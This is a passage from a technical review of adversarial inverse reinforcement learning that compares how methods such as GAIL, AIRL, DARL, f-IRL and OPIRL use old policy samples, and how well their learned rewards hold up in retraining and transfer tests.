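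Chirra and colleagues use PPO by default and train the discriminator with rollouts from the current policy as negatives. They use a language model to search for new reward formulas, then compare the best one with GAIL's and others over 16 seeds. Because they hold the learner and the negatives fixed, a difference in score can be attributed to the formula. Varying only the negatives in the same way would answer the question that the comparisons between complete methods leave open.

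They use the name "AIRL" only for the log-ratio reward, as in Orsini and colleagues' results on reward formulas, and not for the full method of Fu and colleagues. Scores for "AIRL" in different papers may therefore come from different algorithms, which could mislead a reader who compares them.

### Which changes occur together

The table lists what differed in the four comparisons that have the most bearing on old samples.

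| Source | Methods | Policy update | Negatives | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kostrikov and colleagues | GAIL and DAC | On-policy and replay | Current and replay | Reward formula, absorbing states, gradient penalty, number of updates |
| Hoshino and colleagues | AIRL and OPIRL | On-policy and replay | On-policy and replay | Reward used for the policy, behavioural-cloning loss |
| Orsini and colleagues | PPO and three off-policy learners | On-policy and replay | Replay for both | Other shared settings chosen at random |
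| Chang and colleagues | DAC and AILBoost | Replay for both | Uniform and weighted replay | Discriminator loss, update schedule, ensemble |

None of these compares current negatives with old ones while keeping everything else the same. The cleanest design would cross two learners, such as PPO and SAC, with two sets of negatives, one from the latest policy and one from the whole run. All four versions would need the same reward formula, regulariser and number of discriminator updates per environment step. They would also have to run until returns stopped improving, since a fixed limit of a million steps favours the faster learner.

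There is still strong evidence that updating the policy from replayed samples speeds up learning. Replay-trained learners needed fewer interactions than on-policy learners in every comparison, across different research groups, tasks and programs. For the discriminator, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that old, uncorrected negatives don't prevent fast learning and that very large buffers work at least as well as moderately large ones.

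### Differences between seeds

The results on stability are less consistent. In Hoshino and colleagues' table, DAC varied less between seeds than f-IRL on four of the five tasks, but far more on Ant. AIRL had the smallest standard deviation on Hopper, but only because every run failed. f-IRL's greater spread may partly reflect runs that were still improving when training stopped, because small differences in learning speed then produce large differences in return.

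Five seeds are also too few to measure stability well. On Hopper, DAC scored 3,499 ± 29 with one demonstration and 2,785 ± 1,391 with four. OPIRL's score on Ant fell from 4,341 with one demonstration to 2,753 ± 2,618 with four, then rose to 5,063 with sixteen. Extra demonstrations are unlikely to have made the task harder, so a few failed runs probably account for both drops. Sen and Bhatnagar also report high variance in returns during training, which they call a common problem with off-policy methods. They propose training the critic on replayed samples and updating the policy with on-policy samples.

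Orsini and colleagues' study shows sensitivity to settings better than sensitivity to seeds, because it trained only about one agent for each combination of settings and task. A poor score could therefore come from the settings or the seed. In the first sweep, 90% of the combinations finished Humanoid with less than 6% of the expert's score, although the best matched the expert. After the researchers removed the poor options, including PPO, the corresponding figure was 51%. A method that looks unstable in one paper may just have had unsuitable settings.

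### What the policy's return leaves out

A high return shows that the sequence of rewards used during training led one policy to good behaviour. Each reward had to be useful only to the policy at that time. The policy's return doesn't depend on how the final reward scores behaviour the policy gave up much earlier in training.

In the three-region example, a policy that matches the expert earns the same true return whether the final learned reward is zero everywhere or still ranks the regions correctly. A benchmark that scores only the policy would rate the two rewards equally, though a new agent could learn only from the one that ranks the regions.

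A policy can also perform well for reasons other than the learned reward. DAC's experiment with a constant discriminator showed how well a hopping robot can perform with only a survival bonus, and OPIRL's behavioural-cloning loss trains the policy directly on the expert's actions. Sen and Bhatnagar's agent came close to the expert's return without learning a separate reward function that could be used to train a new agent.

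## Tests that train a new agent on the finished reward

In a retraining test, researchers freeze the learned reward when adversarial training ends, train a randomly initialised policy on it in the same environment, and measure that policy's true return. This is the most direct test of whether a reward has overfitted to the latest rollouts. The new policy begins with clumsy behaviour that the final discriminator may not have trained on for hundreds of rounds. Mistakes in the frozen reward also stay uncorrected, whereas during adversarial training, a policy that exploits a mistake produces new negatives that the discriminator learns to score lower.

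### Running the test and reading the result

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards from preferences instead of demonstrations. A simulated labeller chose the better of two short clips of behaviour, and a network learned a reward that explained the choices. The reward and the policy trained together, as in GAIL, but without a discriminator. The paper calls this policy the "sampler" and the new policy, trained on the finished reward, the "relearner".

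On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labelling and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each, so that one lucky run could not decide the result. Samplers that trained longer earned higher true returns, but the rewards learned with them produced worse relearners.

The method kept all its old comparisons, so a lack of stored data doesn't explain the failure. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the samplers with more training improved so quickly that few clips showed poor or mediocre behaviour. A store of old samples helps a new agent only if it contains enough of the behaviour the agent starts with. McKinney and colleagues did not see the same trend in small tabular environments.

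Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward can fail a retraining test if the learner is unable to optimise it. Training the same learner on the true reward is a useful control. A flawed reward can also pass. If the true reward ranks three states A, B, C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A, and the mistake appears only when A becomes unreachable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that the test evaluates the reward only on transitions that the trained policy visits.

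A new policy that inherits weights from the old policy or critic may skip the early behaviour that the test is meant to cover. Tests with language models usually can't start from random weights. *IR³* (2026), which reconstructs the reward behind an already trained language model, starts its new policy from the same initial model as the original. The new policy recovered 96–99% of the original's gains, but the initial model could already write, so the reward had a narrower range of behaviour to score than a reward for a robot that starts with random movements.

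The scale of the reward can also affect the result. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy earns the most, but it does change what SAC learns if the entropy bonus has a fixed weight. In the three-region example, the highest and lowest values differ by 0.50 for the latest-only reward and by 4.39 for the half-and-half reward. The same bonus would therefore be almost nine times as large relative to the latest-only reward's range, and a new agent might behave too randomly even where that reward ranks the regions correctly.

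The result can depend on how long the new agent trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that learns a correction to a flawed reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The glucose policy got worse when it trained for much longer than it had during reward learning, but extra training helped in the pandemic simulation.

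### f-IRL and stationary rewards

Ni and colleagues call a discriminator's reward non-stationary because it depends on the current policy. Their method, f-IRL, reverses this dependence. It derives the policy from the current reward and adjusts the reward until that policy visits the same states as the expert.

Let L be the divergence between the expert's state distribution ρE and the distribution ρθ that results from optimising a reward rθ. For trajectories of T states and an entropy bonus with weight α, Ni and colleagues derive

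∇L = (1/(αT)) · cov(Σₜ h(ρE(sₜ)/ρθ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇rθ(sₜ))

The covariance is over the policy's trajectories, and h is a decreasing function that depends on the divergence. For the forward KL divergence, KL(ρE‖ρθ), h(u) = −u. A gradient descent step raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the policy does.

Suppose each trajectory in the three-region example visits just one region, and each region has its own adjustable reward. With the forward KL divergence, every step then adds a multiple of ρE − ρθ to the rewards. Against the early policy, the changes are proportional to −0.79 in A, −0.06 in B and 0.85 in C. Against the latest policy, they are proportional to 0, −0.05 and 0.05. One step of each gives −0.79, −0.11 and 0.90, which ranks the regions correctly. Region A keeps its low reward because the later step doesn't change it, whereas a GAIL discriminator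 trained to its optimum would move the log-ratio reward there to zero. With a neural network, updates for B and C can still change the reward in A.

The derivation of f-IRL assumes that the policy is optimal for each new reward, but training it to that point every time would take a lot of compute. In the benchmark experiments, Ni and colleagues instead train SAC for ten episodes per reward step, starting from the previous policy and critic. f-IRL therefore trains its policy from a replay buffer but uses samples from the current policy as negatives for the reward.

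In the retraining test, SAC was trained from scratch to convergence on each finished reward. The table gives true returns as a fraction of the expert's, with one demonstration per task. "Original" is the policy trained alongside the reward. MaxEnt IRL is an older method that raises the reward on the expert's states and lowers it on the current policy's states. The f-IRL figures average three versions that use different divergences.

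| Task | MaxEnt IRL, original | MaxEnt IRL, new | f-IRL, original | f-IRL, new | AIRL, original | AIRL, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.01 | Not tested |
| Walker2d | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Ant | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.00 | Not tested |

The AIRL result is weak evidence of policy dependence because this version of AIRL never learned to imitate, and testing a reward from a failed run reveals little about rewards from successful ones. Ni and colleagues reimplemented AIRL with SAC and report that it failed despite extensive tuning. Fu and colleagues used TRPO, and their AIRL scored slightly above the expert on HalfCheetah.

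The other two methods are more informative because they update the reward using only the expert's data and the current policy's rollouts. New agents trained on their rewards still did about as well as the original policies, and did better on Ant. A reusable reward therefore doesn't require negatives from old policies, at least on these tasks and when the reward accumulates small changes instead of tracking the latest density ratio.

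### DARL and averages of old discriminators

*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* gives stronger evidence that ordinary adversarial rewards depend on the policy. On HalfCheetah, Luo and colleagues saved a GAIL discriminator every five rounds. They also trained a separate policy on the true reward, saved its rollouts as it progressed from clumsy to skilled, and scored all of them with every saved discriminator. The early discriminators classified the clumsy rollouts as non-expert, but the final one failed to do so and gave them higher rewards than the skilled rollouts.

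A new agent would run into this failure immediately. However, the experiment covers only one task and can't separate the effects of forgetting from those of the moving target.

The DARL method saves the discriminator every five rounds of a 500-round run and averages the GAIL rewards from the 100 copies. It also passes the state and action through separate encoders before they reach the discriminator. A penalty with weight η discourages the encoders from keeping information that predicts the next state, to keep the discriminator from learning shaping terms that work only under the training dynamics.

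Luo and colleagues tested DARL on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant, using PPO and eight demonstrations. Most of the methods they compared had imitated the expert well. On HalfCheetah, for example, GAIL's policy scored 4,252 and the expert scored 3,930. Failed imitation therefore can't explain poor retraining results here, although it can for Ni and colleagues' AIRL.

In the original environments, new agents trained on DARL's reward reached the expert's level on every task except Hopper, where setting η to zero worked better. Without the ensemble and the penalty, DARL reduces to GAIL, and new agents did not reach the expert's level on any task. On HalfCheetah, the ensemble with η = 0 could train a new agent in the original environment but not under changed gravity, and saving more copies generally helped. The paper gives these results only as curves, but they suggest that the ensemble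 makes the reward reusable and that the encoding helps it still work when the dynamics change.

It is less clear whether DARL's ensemble helps because its members are old or because there are many of them. In a small grid environment, McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks trained at the same time. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, whereas many relearners trained with a single network did much worse. Averaging reduced the spuriously high rewards that single networks gave to rarely visited states. DARL's 100 copies may have had the same effect. Testing an ensemble of 100 discriminators trained only against the final policy would separate the two explanations.

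Luo and colleagues also trained a policy on the learned reward and measured "reward consistency", the fraction of updates in which the learned and true returns moved in the same direction. Guessing would give about 0.5. They report reward consistency only for environments with gravity drawn from 20 values between −18.0 and −5.3.

| Task | DARL | GAIL | GAIL-B | AIRL, state only | AIRL, state and action |
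|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.42 |

GAIL-B, which keeps the full history of negatives, did better than GAIL on three tasks and much worse on HalfCheetah. The paper's settings give the other methods a discriminator buffer of 100,000 transitions, or ten rounds, so this compares a long history with a short one. GAIL-B also had the best imitation score of all the methods on HalfCheetah, 4,590, which illustrates that the original policy's return is a poor guide to the quality of the reward.

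Interpreting the consistency scores requires some caution because each reward is judged on the policies it trained, and these differ between methods. If training stalls, the true return changes mostly at random and the score drifts towards 0.5.

Under changed gravity, new agents trained on DARL's reward learned about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and sometimes faster, while the other learned rewards failed. When joint damping also changed, the new Ant agent trained on DARL's reward did much worse than GAIL's original policy did when reused. DARL is also sensitive to η, which ranged from 0.0003 to 1 across the tasks, and someone without the true reward would have no obvious way to choose η.

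### EvIL and restarts during training

Sapora and colleagues ran the retraining test on a GAIL-style method whose discriminator took only states as input, using 100 expert trajectories and PPO as the learner. On Ant, the new agents ended with negative true returns. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, they stopped improving well below the expert's level.

The first remedy, IRL++, uses the buffer of all past trajectories and the occasional policy resets. It also trains five policies, each with its own discriminator, and averages the five rewards. Unlike DARL's copies, these discriminators are all current. New agents trained on the resulting rewards did much better, although they learned slowly on Walker and Ant.

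EvIL adds a shaping term to speed up learning. An evolutionary search tries 64 candidate terms in each of 300 generations and favours those that help an agent learn fastest. This takes 19,200 partial training runs, so the method is practical only with a fast simulator. With the evolved term, new agents matched or beat the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points more than with the ordinary reward. Using the expert's critic for shaping slowed learning on three of the four tasks. Sapora and colleagues suspect that such a critic is accurate only in states that a good policy visits, which is much the same problem as policy dependence.

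The retraining returns appear only as curves, but an ablation reports how strongly the learned reward correlated with the true one:

| Method | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary IRL with buffer | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| EvIL | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| EvIL without buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| EvIL without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |

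The first two rows are close to the controlled experiment that the benchmark comparisons lack. Both use PPO, and the only stated change is that the discriminator is trained on old negatives as well as new ones. With five agents, the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.43.

Resets helped more than the buffer, which added little once resets were in place. The buffer did raise EvIL's correlation from 0.57 to 0.67. But EvIL without its penalty on the size of the reward scored 0.61, no better than ordinary IRL with resets alone, and the buffer seems to be the main difference between those two. The small gain from adding the buffer to resets makes sense if both work by supplying examples of beginners' behaviour. A larger reward network made the correlation worse, so the ordinary network's forgetting was probably not due to a lack of capacity.

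I would not put too much weight on the exact numbers.

Shaping can lower the correlation between two rewards that lead to the same best policy, so Gleave and colleagues remove the shaping before comparing rewards. Sapora and colleagues don't mention doing this, and they measured the correlation only on states the learner visited.

### Old samples, old discriminators or a different objective

| Remedy | Examples | What it stores | Main cost |
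|---|---|---|---|
| Keep old samples | GAIL-B, IRL++ | Past transitions | Negatives no longer match the current policy |
| Keep old discriminators | DARL | Copies of the network | Every copy has to score every step |
| Change the objective | f-IRL | One reward network | More policy training per reward update |

Old discriminators usually take less memory than old samples. On HalfCheetah, each transition in GAIL-B's buffer has 17 numbers for the state and six for the action, so five million transitions take 115 million numbers. DARL's 100 discriminator copies have about four million weights in total. GAIL-B's buffer is no longer needed once training ends, but using DARL's reward still requires all 100 copies.

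Averaging also dilutes what the early discriminators learned. Suppose the ensemble in the three-region example contains only ideal discriminators, some for the early policy and the rest for the latest one. With GAIL's reward, about 30% of them must be for the early policy before the average ranks A below B, whereas a single discriminator trained on a buffer needs only 0.7% of its negatives to come from that policy. But each DARL discriminator trains on fairly recent samples, so the policy in training avoids the bias of a full buffer.

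Changing the objective avoids both kinds of storage, but f-IRL's guarantee depends on optimising the policy for each reward. Some recent work on humanoid motion removes the policy from reward learning. *FMP* (2026) notes that adversarial motion priors need retraining for every policy, and describes an alternative, SMP, that trains a generative model on the motion data in advance. The frozen model then supplies the reward for many tasks. Because it does not learn from policy samples, it cannot forget earlier policies, though a fixed reward can still give a new agent too little guidance, as random expert distillation did.

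The comparison of GAIL-B with DARL comes closest to testing these remedies directly against each other. DARL's reward consistency was higher on all four tasks, by 0.18 to 0.59, but DARL also had its encoders, and the tests changed gravity. Sapora and colleagues isolate the buffer's effect more cleanly but don't test old discriminators. Neither study includes f-IRL.

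## Tests that move the reward to a changed environment

In a transfer test, researchers freeze the learned reward and use it to train a new policy after changing the layout of the environment or the agent's body. The reward can fail because it suits only the last policy from its own training, as in the retraining tests, or because it depends on details of the original dynamics. Transfer results are therefore weaker evidence about the effect of old samples than retraining results. Several groups have run nearly the same two tests and got conflicting results on whether on-policy or off-policy training produces the more portable reward.

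### The shifting maze and the disabled ant

Both tests come from Fu and colleagues. In the maze, a point has to reach a goal behind a wall. The only way around the wall is on the left during reward learning and on the right at test time, so an agent that repeats the old route gets stuck. In the second test, a four-legged "ant" first learns to run, and then Fu and colleagues shrink and disable its two front legs. The original ant runs sideways, but the disabled one has to turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs.

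The table gives scores averaged over five runs, all with TRPO as the learner. Wizwand's benchmark listing, *Transfer Learning on Point Mass-Maze shifting (test)*, reproduces the maze column.

| What the agent has in the new environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | No forward movement |
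| GAN-GCL reward, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL reward, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL's old policy, not retrained | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the state-only AIRL reward was almost as good as the true one. On the ant, training with it reached 41% of the score reached with the true reward, which is enough to crawl. Fu and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between runs.

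The two AIRL rows are the most informative to compare because they differ only in whether the reward term g can depend on the action. Fu and colleagues found the same difference in their 16-state environments. After they redrew the transition probabilities, the state-only reward still led to an optimal policy, but the state-action reward led to one only slightly better than random.

The comparison with GAIL favours AIRL, because the AIRL agent trained on the new body while the GAIL agent had to use its old policy unchanged. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, still cites the ant as a dramatic demonstration that AIRL's rewards are portable and GAIL's agents are not. GAN-GCL's rewards were used to train a new agent, but GAN-GCL had also learned poorly on the ordinary ant. The table is therefore good evidence for leaving the action out of AIRL's reward,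 but weak evidence about how other rewards would transfer.

There may be alternatives to leaving the action out of the reward. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that rewards for walking normally include a penalty for large actions, which a state-only reward cannot express. AIRL's guarantee assumes a state-only true reward, so it does not strictly cover such tasks. Their method lets the reward depend on the action and instead constrains the shaping term, replacing AIRL's free function h with "empowerment", a measure of how much the agent's actions can influence the next state. They tested it on a maze and a crippled ant similar to those used by Fu and colleagues, and report significantly better results than earlier methods. They update the policy with TRPO or PPO, and their pseudocode trains the discriminator on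 the newest rollouts.

Fu and colleagues' choice of network may also have contributed to AIRL's success. They made g a linear function of the state and used a neural network only for the shaping term h. Suppose the regions A, B and C of the earlier example lay along a line. A linear reward would have to rise or fall steadily from A to C, so it could not score B below both A and C, which the latest-only reward did. A linear function also has little capacity to memorise samples or change its score in one region alone. AIRL's negatives came from the last 20 iterations as well as the current one, but the linear g could have prevented much of the policy dependence without the older samples.

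### Rewards learned from a replay buffer

Arnob repeated both tests with a state-only reward from the replay-trained version of AIRL. The agent reached the goal in the maze, but results varied widely between the ten seeds. It failed on the disabled ant, although the method had imitated the expert well on the ordinary one. Arnob shows these results only as curves.

Arnob suggests that the leg lengths used may have favoured Fu and colleagues' method. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the paper's appendix, SAC trained on the true reward averaged 1,089 on the disabled ant after a million steps. SAC can therefore learn to move this body, so the failure must have come from the learned reward or from how the retraining began.

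Arnob started the retraining from the policy that had already imitated the expert, and notes that such a policy explores little. In the maze, performance improved and varied less when a trained policy took up to 100 steps before the learning agent took over. Building the policy from eight component networks also reduced the variation, but only if Arnob retrained the components as well as the network that combined them. The ant failed with either kind of policy. Arnob doesn't report continuing to train the same imitating policy on the true reward, which would be necessary to find out whether the learned reward was at fault.

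Hoshino and colleagues had more success with OPIRL, which also takes its negatives from a replay buffer. They tested it in the maze, on an "amputated" ant with two shortened front legs, and on a "big" ant with legs twice as long. The table gives means and standard deviations over five seeds. The DAC scores are for the old policy without retraining.

| Method | Maze | Amputated ant | Big ant |
|---|---|---|---|
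| True reward | −8.4 ± 2.2 | 729.9 ± 9.1 | 5,419 ± 65 |
| OPIRL | −14.4 ± 1.2 | 621.9 ± 5.0 | 2,024 ± 1,435 |
| f-IRL | −120.0 ± 31.0 | 463.1 ± 113.6 | 554 ± 317 |
| AIRL | −44.4 ± 12.0 | −9.1 ± 33.0 | −43 ± 32 |
| DAC (policy only) | −32.1 ± 2.9 | −39.4 ± 18.9 | −4 ± 25 |

Hoshino and colleagues describe OPIRL's performance on the ants as "near-optimal". This is reasonable for the amputated ant, where OPIRL reached 85% of the true reward's score with little variation, but not for the big ant, where it reached 37% and the standard deviation was 71% of the mean. The big ant should have been easier, because it can run in much the same way as the original, whereas the amputated ant has to turn round.

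The maze scores can also be compared with those in Fu and colleagues' table. The true reward scored about the same in both papers (−8.45 and −8.4), so the two mazes probably use the same scale. If they do, OPIRL's −14.4 is worse than the original AIRL's −8.82. OPIRL clearly beat Hoshino and colleagues' own AIRL run, but that run scored −44.4, worse than every method in Fu and colleagues' table.

### Learning the reward with PPO or with SAC

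The opposite finding comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They learned AIRL rewards with either PPO or SAC, then trained a policy on each finished reward with either PPO or SAC, which gives four combinations. They ran five seeds of each on five transfers:

- from a maze with the passage on the right to one with it on the left
- from the right-hand maze to a more complicated "multi" maze
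- from a "double" maze to the multi maze
- from the ordinary ant to the disabled ant
- from the ordinary ant to one with legs twice as long

The best combination was to learn the reward with PPO and then train the new policy with SAC. It came close to SAC trained on the true reward in all five transfers and beat OPIRL in each. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy. The paper presents these results as curves, without exact figures for the gaps.

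Poor imitation probably doesn't explain the result. On four ordinary tasks (Swimmer, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah), Zhang and colleagues found that AIRL with SAC learned faster than AIRL with PPO and reached higher returns. Their transfer results are a counterexample to their own argument that a good policy guarantees a good reward, at least when the environment changes. McKinney and colleagues' retraining tests showed a similar pattern.

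The PPO-trained rewards took much longer to learn than OPIRL's. Zhang and colleagues count a reward as learned after four million steps in the maze and nine million on the ant, whereas Hoshino and colleagues stopped OPIRL's reward training after half a million. To check that their success did not depend on when they saved the reward, Zhang and colleagues also saved six versions from the last million steps of each run. Every version trained a good new policy in the changed environment. If these rewards had suited only the policy at the time they were saved, a new agent should have struggled with them.

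### Two explanations for the difference

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) also includes the same five transfers and four combinations. The two papers give different reasons for blaming SAC, but both first argue that the environment is not at fault.

That argument replaces Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition. Both papers hold that AIRL can recover a state-only reward up to a constant if rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of states. *On Reward Transferability* proves that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy this condition. But the condition cannot be sufficient. If actions have no effect on the next state, every policy is optimal under every state-only reward, so demonstrations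 carry no information about which reward is the true one, even though P can still satisfy the condition. The environment could therefore still cause some poor transfer.

*Rethinking* blames SAC's entropy bonus, which has weight α. It derives this form for a reward that AIRL recovers with SAC:

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + γα · E[log π(a′|s′)]

Here r is the true reward and Φ is some function of the state. The terms in Φ are ordinary shaping. The last term depends on how random the policy is in the next state, and the policy depends on the old dynamics, so the reward would still depend on those dynamics in the new environment.

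The last term appears only because the derivation includes the entropy bonus when computing values under the learned reward but omits it under the true one. If the expert also acts under an entropy bonus of the same weight, the term cancels. Fu and colleagues' original proof includes the bonus on both sides, and the demonstrators in Zhang and colleagues' imitation experiments were SAC agents. AIRL's log-ratio reward already includes an entropy bonus, so one is present even with PPO, and SAC adds a second.

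Suppose that in a one-step task the expert chooses action *a* 90% of the time and action *b* 10% of the time. With negatives from the current policy, the optimal f is log πE, so it differs by log 9 between the two actions regardless of the learner. Adding a second entropy bonus of weight 0.2 would make the policy too random, choosing *a* about 86% of the time, but f would still be correct. Over many steps, a too-random policy would also visit different states, which could affect f, so the entropy explanation is possible. But old negatives would distort f more directly, because f would then also depend on how much the current policy's actions differ from those in the buffer.

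A learner with a replay buffer and no entropy bonus could have helped separate the two causes. Zhang and colleagues tried TD3, which is such a learner, but its returns in the original maze varied greatly across ten seeds. They attributed this to vanishing gradients. Imitation was too unreliable for the runs to test transfer.

*On Reward Transferability* blames training variance instead. It assumes that an off-policy critic multiplies each update by the ratio

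w = π(a|s)/πb(a|s)

where πb is the policy that collected the sample. The average of w is 1 and its variance is E[w²] − 1. If the old policy chose two actions equally often and the current one chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, w is 1.8 or 0.2 and its variance is 0.64. On-policy, w is always 1 and the variance is zero. According to Zhang and colleagues, the extra variance makes off-policy critic updates unstable, while AIRL needs stable training to recover the reward accurately.

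SAC's critic learns from stored transitions without such a ratio, so this calculation doesn't describe it. Replay could still destabilize training in other ways, such as through the bootstrapping problem that Blondé and colleagues describe, but the paper doesn't measure the variance of its own updates. The paper's argument also concerns only the critic, so it wouldn't apply to old negatives combined with PPO.

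### How far the results can be reconciled

Part of the conflict comes from the length of training. In Hoshino and colleagues' experiments, AIRL had barely begun to imitate the ant after a million steps, and they cite too few interactions as one reason for its poor transfer. Zhang and colleagues trained their PPO version for up to ten million steps. Both results are to be expected if on-policy AIRL learns slowly but eventually produces a good reward.

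It is harder to explain why OPIRL did well in its own paper but worse in Zhang and colleagues' runs, or why AIRL with SAC keeps failing. Like Arnob and like Zhang and colleagues, Ni and colleagues could not match the published score when they ran AIRL with Fu and colleagues' ant. They printed the published score beside their own methods' results, so their comparison is between an AIRL agent retrained with TRPO and agents retrained with SAC.

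The studies also differ in what they gave the new agent:

| Source | Learner during reward learning | Negatives | Reward given to the new agent | Result on the ant with altered front legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | TRPO | Latest and previous 20 iterations | g, state only | 41% of the true reward's score |
| Arnob | SAC | Whole buffer | g, state only | Failed |
| Hoshino and colleagues | OPIRL's off-policy learner | Whole buffer | g, with the action in the formula | 85% of the true reward's score |
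| Zhang and colleagues | PPO | "Policy samples" | log D − log(1 − D) | Close to the true reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | SAC | "Policy samples" | log D − log(1 − D) | Poor |

OPIRL's result is surprising if its reward takes the action as input, because the state-action version of AIRL failed both of Fu and colleagues' tests. But the OPIRL paper may just be writing the formula in its general form, as the AIRL paper does before restricting g to the state.

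Zhang and colleagues' reward, log D − log(1 − D), causes another difficulty because it contains −log π as well as g and the shaping terms. The shaping terms do no harm, because the program computes them from the actual next state. The effect of −log π depends on which policy π refers to, which the published algorithm does not specify. If π is the new agent's own policy, the term is another bonus for randomness. If π is the old policy from the source environment, the new agent gets more reward for actions the old one avoided. PPO and SAC produce policies with different amounts of randomness, so in the second case their rewards could differ even if both runs had learned the same g.

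The ants may not be comparable either. Arnob describes disabled joints with a gear ratio of 1 instead of 150, which makes them about 150 times as hard to move, while Hoshino and colleagues mention only shortened legs. Training on the true reward gave a score of 315.5 in Fu and colleagues' paper, 729.9 in Hoshino and colleagues' and 1,089 in Arnob's. Some of this difference must come from the learning algorithm, since Fu and colleagues used TRPO and Arnob used SAC on what should be the same ant. The original AIRL's score of 130.3 is 41% of Fu and colleagues' true-reward score but would be only 12% of Arnob's. Percentages of the true reward's score should therefore be compared only within one paper.

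### What old negatives could do to transfer

In a retraining test, old negatives help by keeping scores low in places that only a poor agent visits. After the environment changes, a good agent may need to visit those places. Suppose that in the original maze, the expert and the latest policy both spend 30% of their time in the left passage, 1% in the right passage and 69% at the goal, while an early policy visited both passages equally often.

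| | Left passage | Right passage | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's and latest policy's visits | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Early policy's visits | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Log-ratio reward, half the negatives from each policy | −0.15 | −3.02 | 0.44 |

When the wall moves, the right passage becomes the only way to the goal, and it has the lowest reward in the maze. With a discount factor of 0.99, crossing it is worthwhile only if it takes 18 steps or fewer. Otherwise the best policy is to stay in the dead end on the left. Drawing negatives only from the latest policy would avoid penalizing the passage, but it would also make the log-ratio reward zero everywhere.

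AIRL can have the same problem. With buffer negatives, f contains log(ρE(s)/ρR(s)), which depends only on the state, so even a state-only g can learn it. Something similar could happen with the ant, because a full buffer keeps many falls, and an ant crawling on its hind legs may look more like a fallen, untrained ant than like the expert. Arnob's variable maze results and failed ant fit this explanation, but nobody has checked how the learned rewards score the right-hand passage or a crawling posture.

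Demonstrations from more than one environment would address the cause directly, since the expert would then sometimes use the right passage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that rewards can transfer when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Its method first cycles through the available environments to estimate the reward reliably. It then collects demonstrations from whichever environment would most reduce the remaining uncertainty, so it needs far fewer demonstrations. The other experiments in this section learn their reward from a single source environment, so the values they assign to places the expert had no reason to visit are guesses.

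### Comparisons that bear on the age of the negatives

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of PPO with SAC does not isolate the effect of on-policy versus off-policy rewards, and neither paper specifies how old the negatives were. If both versions used only fresh rollouts, only the learner differed. If the SAC version drew its negatives from the replay buffer, the learner and the negatives both differed, and either could have caused the gap. The result does show that a reward from late in a PPO run can train a new SAC agent in a changed environment. Luo and colleagues' DARL also used PPO and passed its tests under changed gravity too, but it did so by averaging old discriminators.

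OPIRL and f-IRL make a closer comparison, since both train their policies from a replay buffer. Only OPIRL uses old negatives, and it transferred better in all three of Hoshino and colleagues' tests. But the two methods also update the reward differently, and f-IRL learns more slowly, so this is only slight evidence in favour of old negatives. f-IRL still scored 463 on the amputated ant, 63% of the true reward's score, which is evidence that a reward can transfer without old negatives.

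Arnob trained AIRL's discriminator on a buffer of the whole run and gave the new agent only g, as did Hoshino and colleagues in OPIRL. On the ant with altered front legs, one reward failed and the other did nearly as well as the true reward. The age of the policy samples can't explain that difference. It more likely arose because Arnob continued from the old policy, because OPIRL used shorter reward training and a different policy objective, or because the ant itself differed.

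## Experiments with language models

Since 2025, several groups have applied adversarial reward learning to language models. Two of them compared discriminators trained with and without negatives from earlier policies, keeping the rest of the method the same. In this setting, the demonstrations are answers written by people or a stronger model. The policy is a language model, and a rollout is an answer it samples for a prompt. The discriminator is a reward model or "critic" that learns to tell the policy's answers from the demonstrations.

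### How text changes the problem

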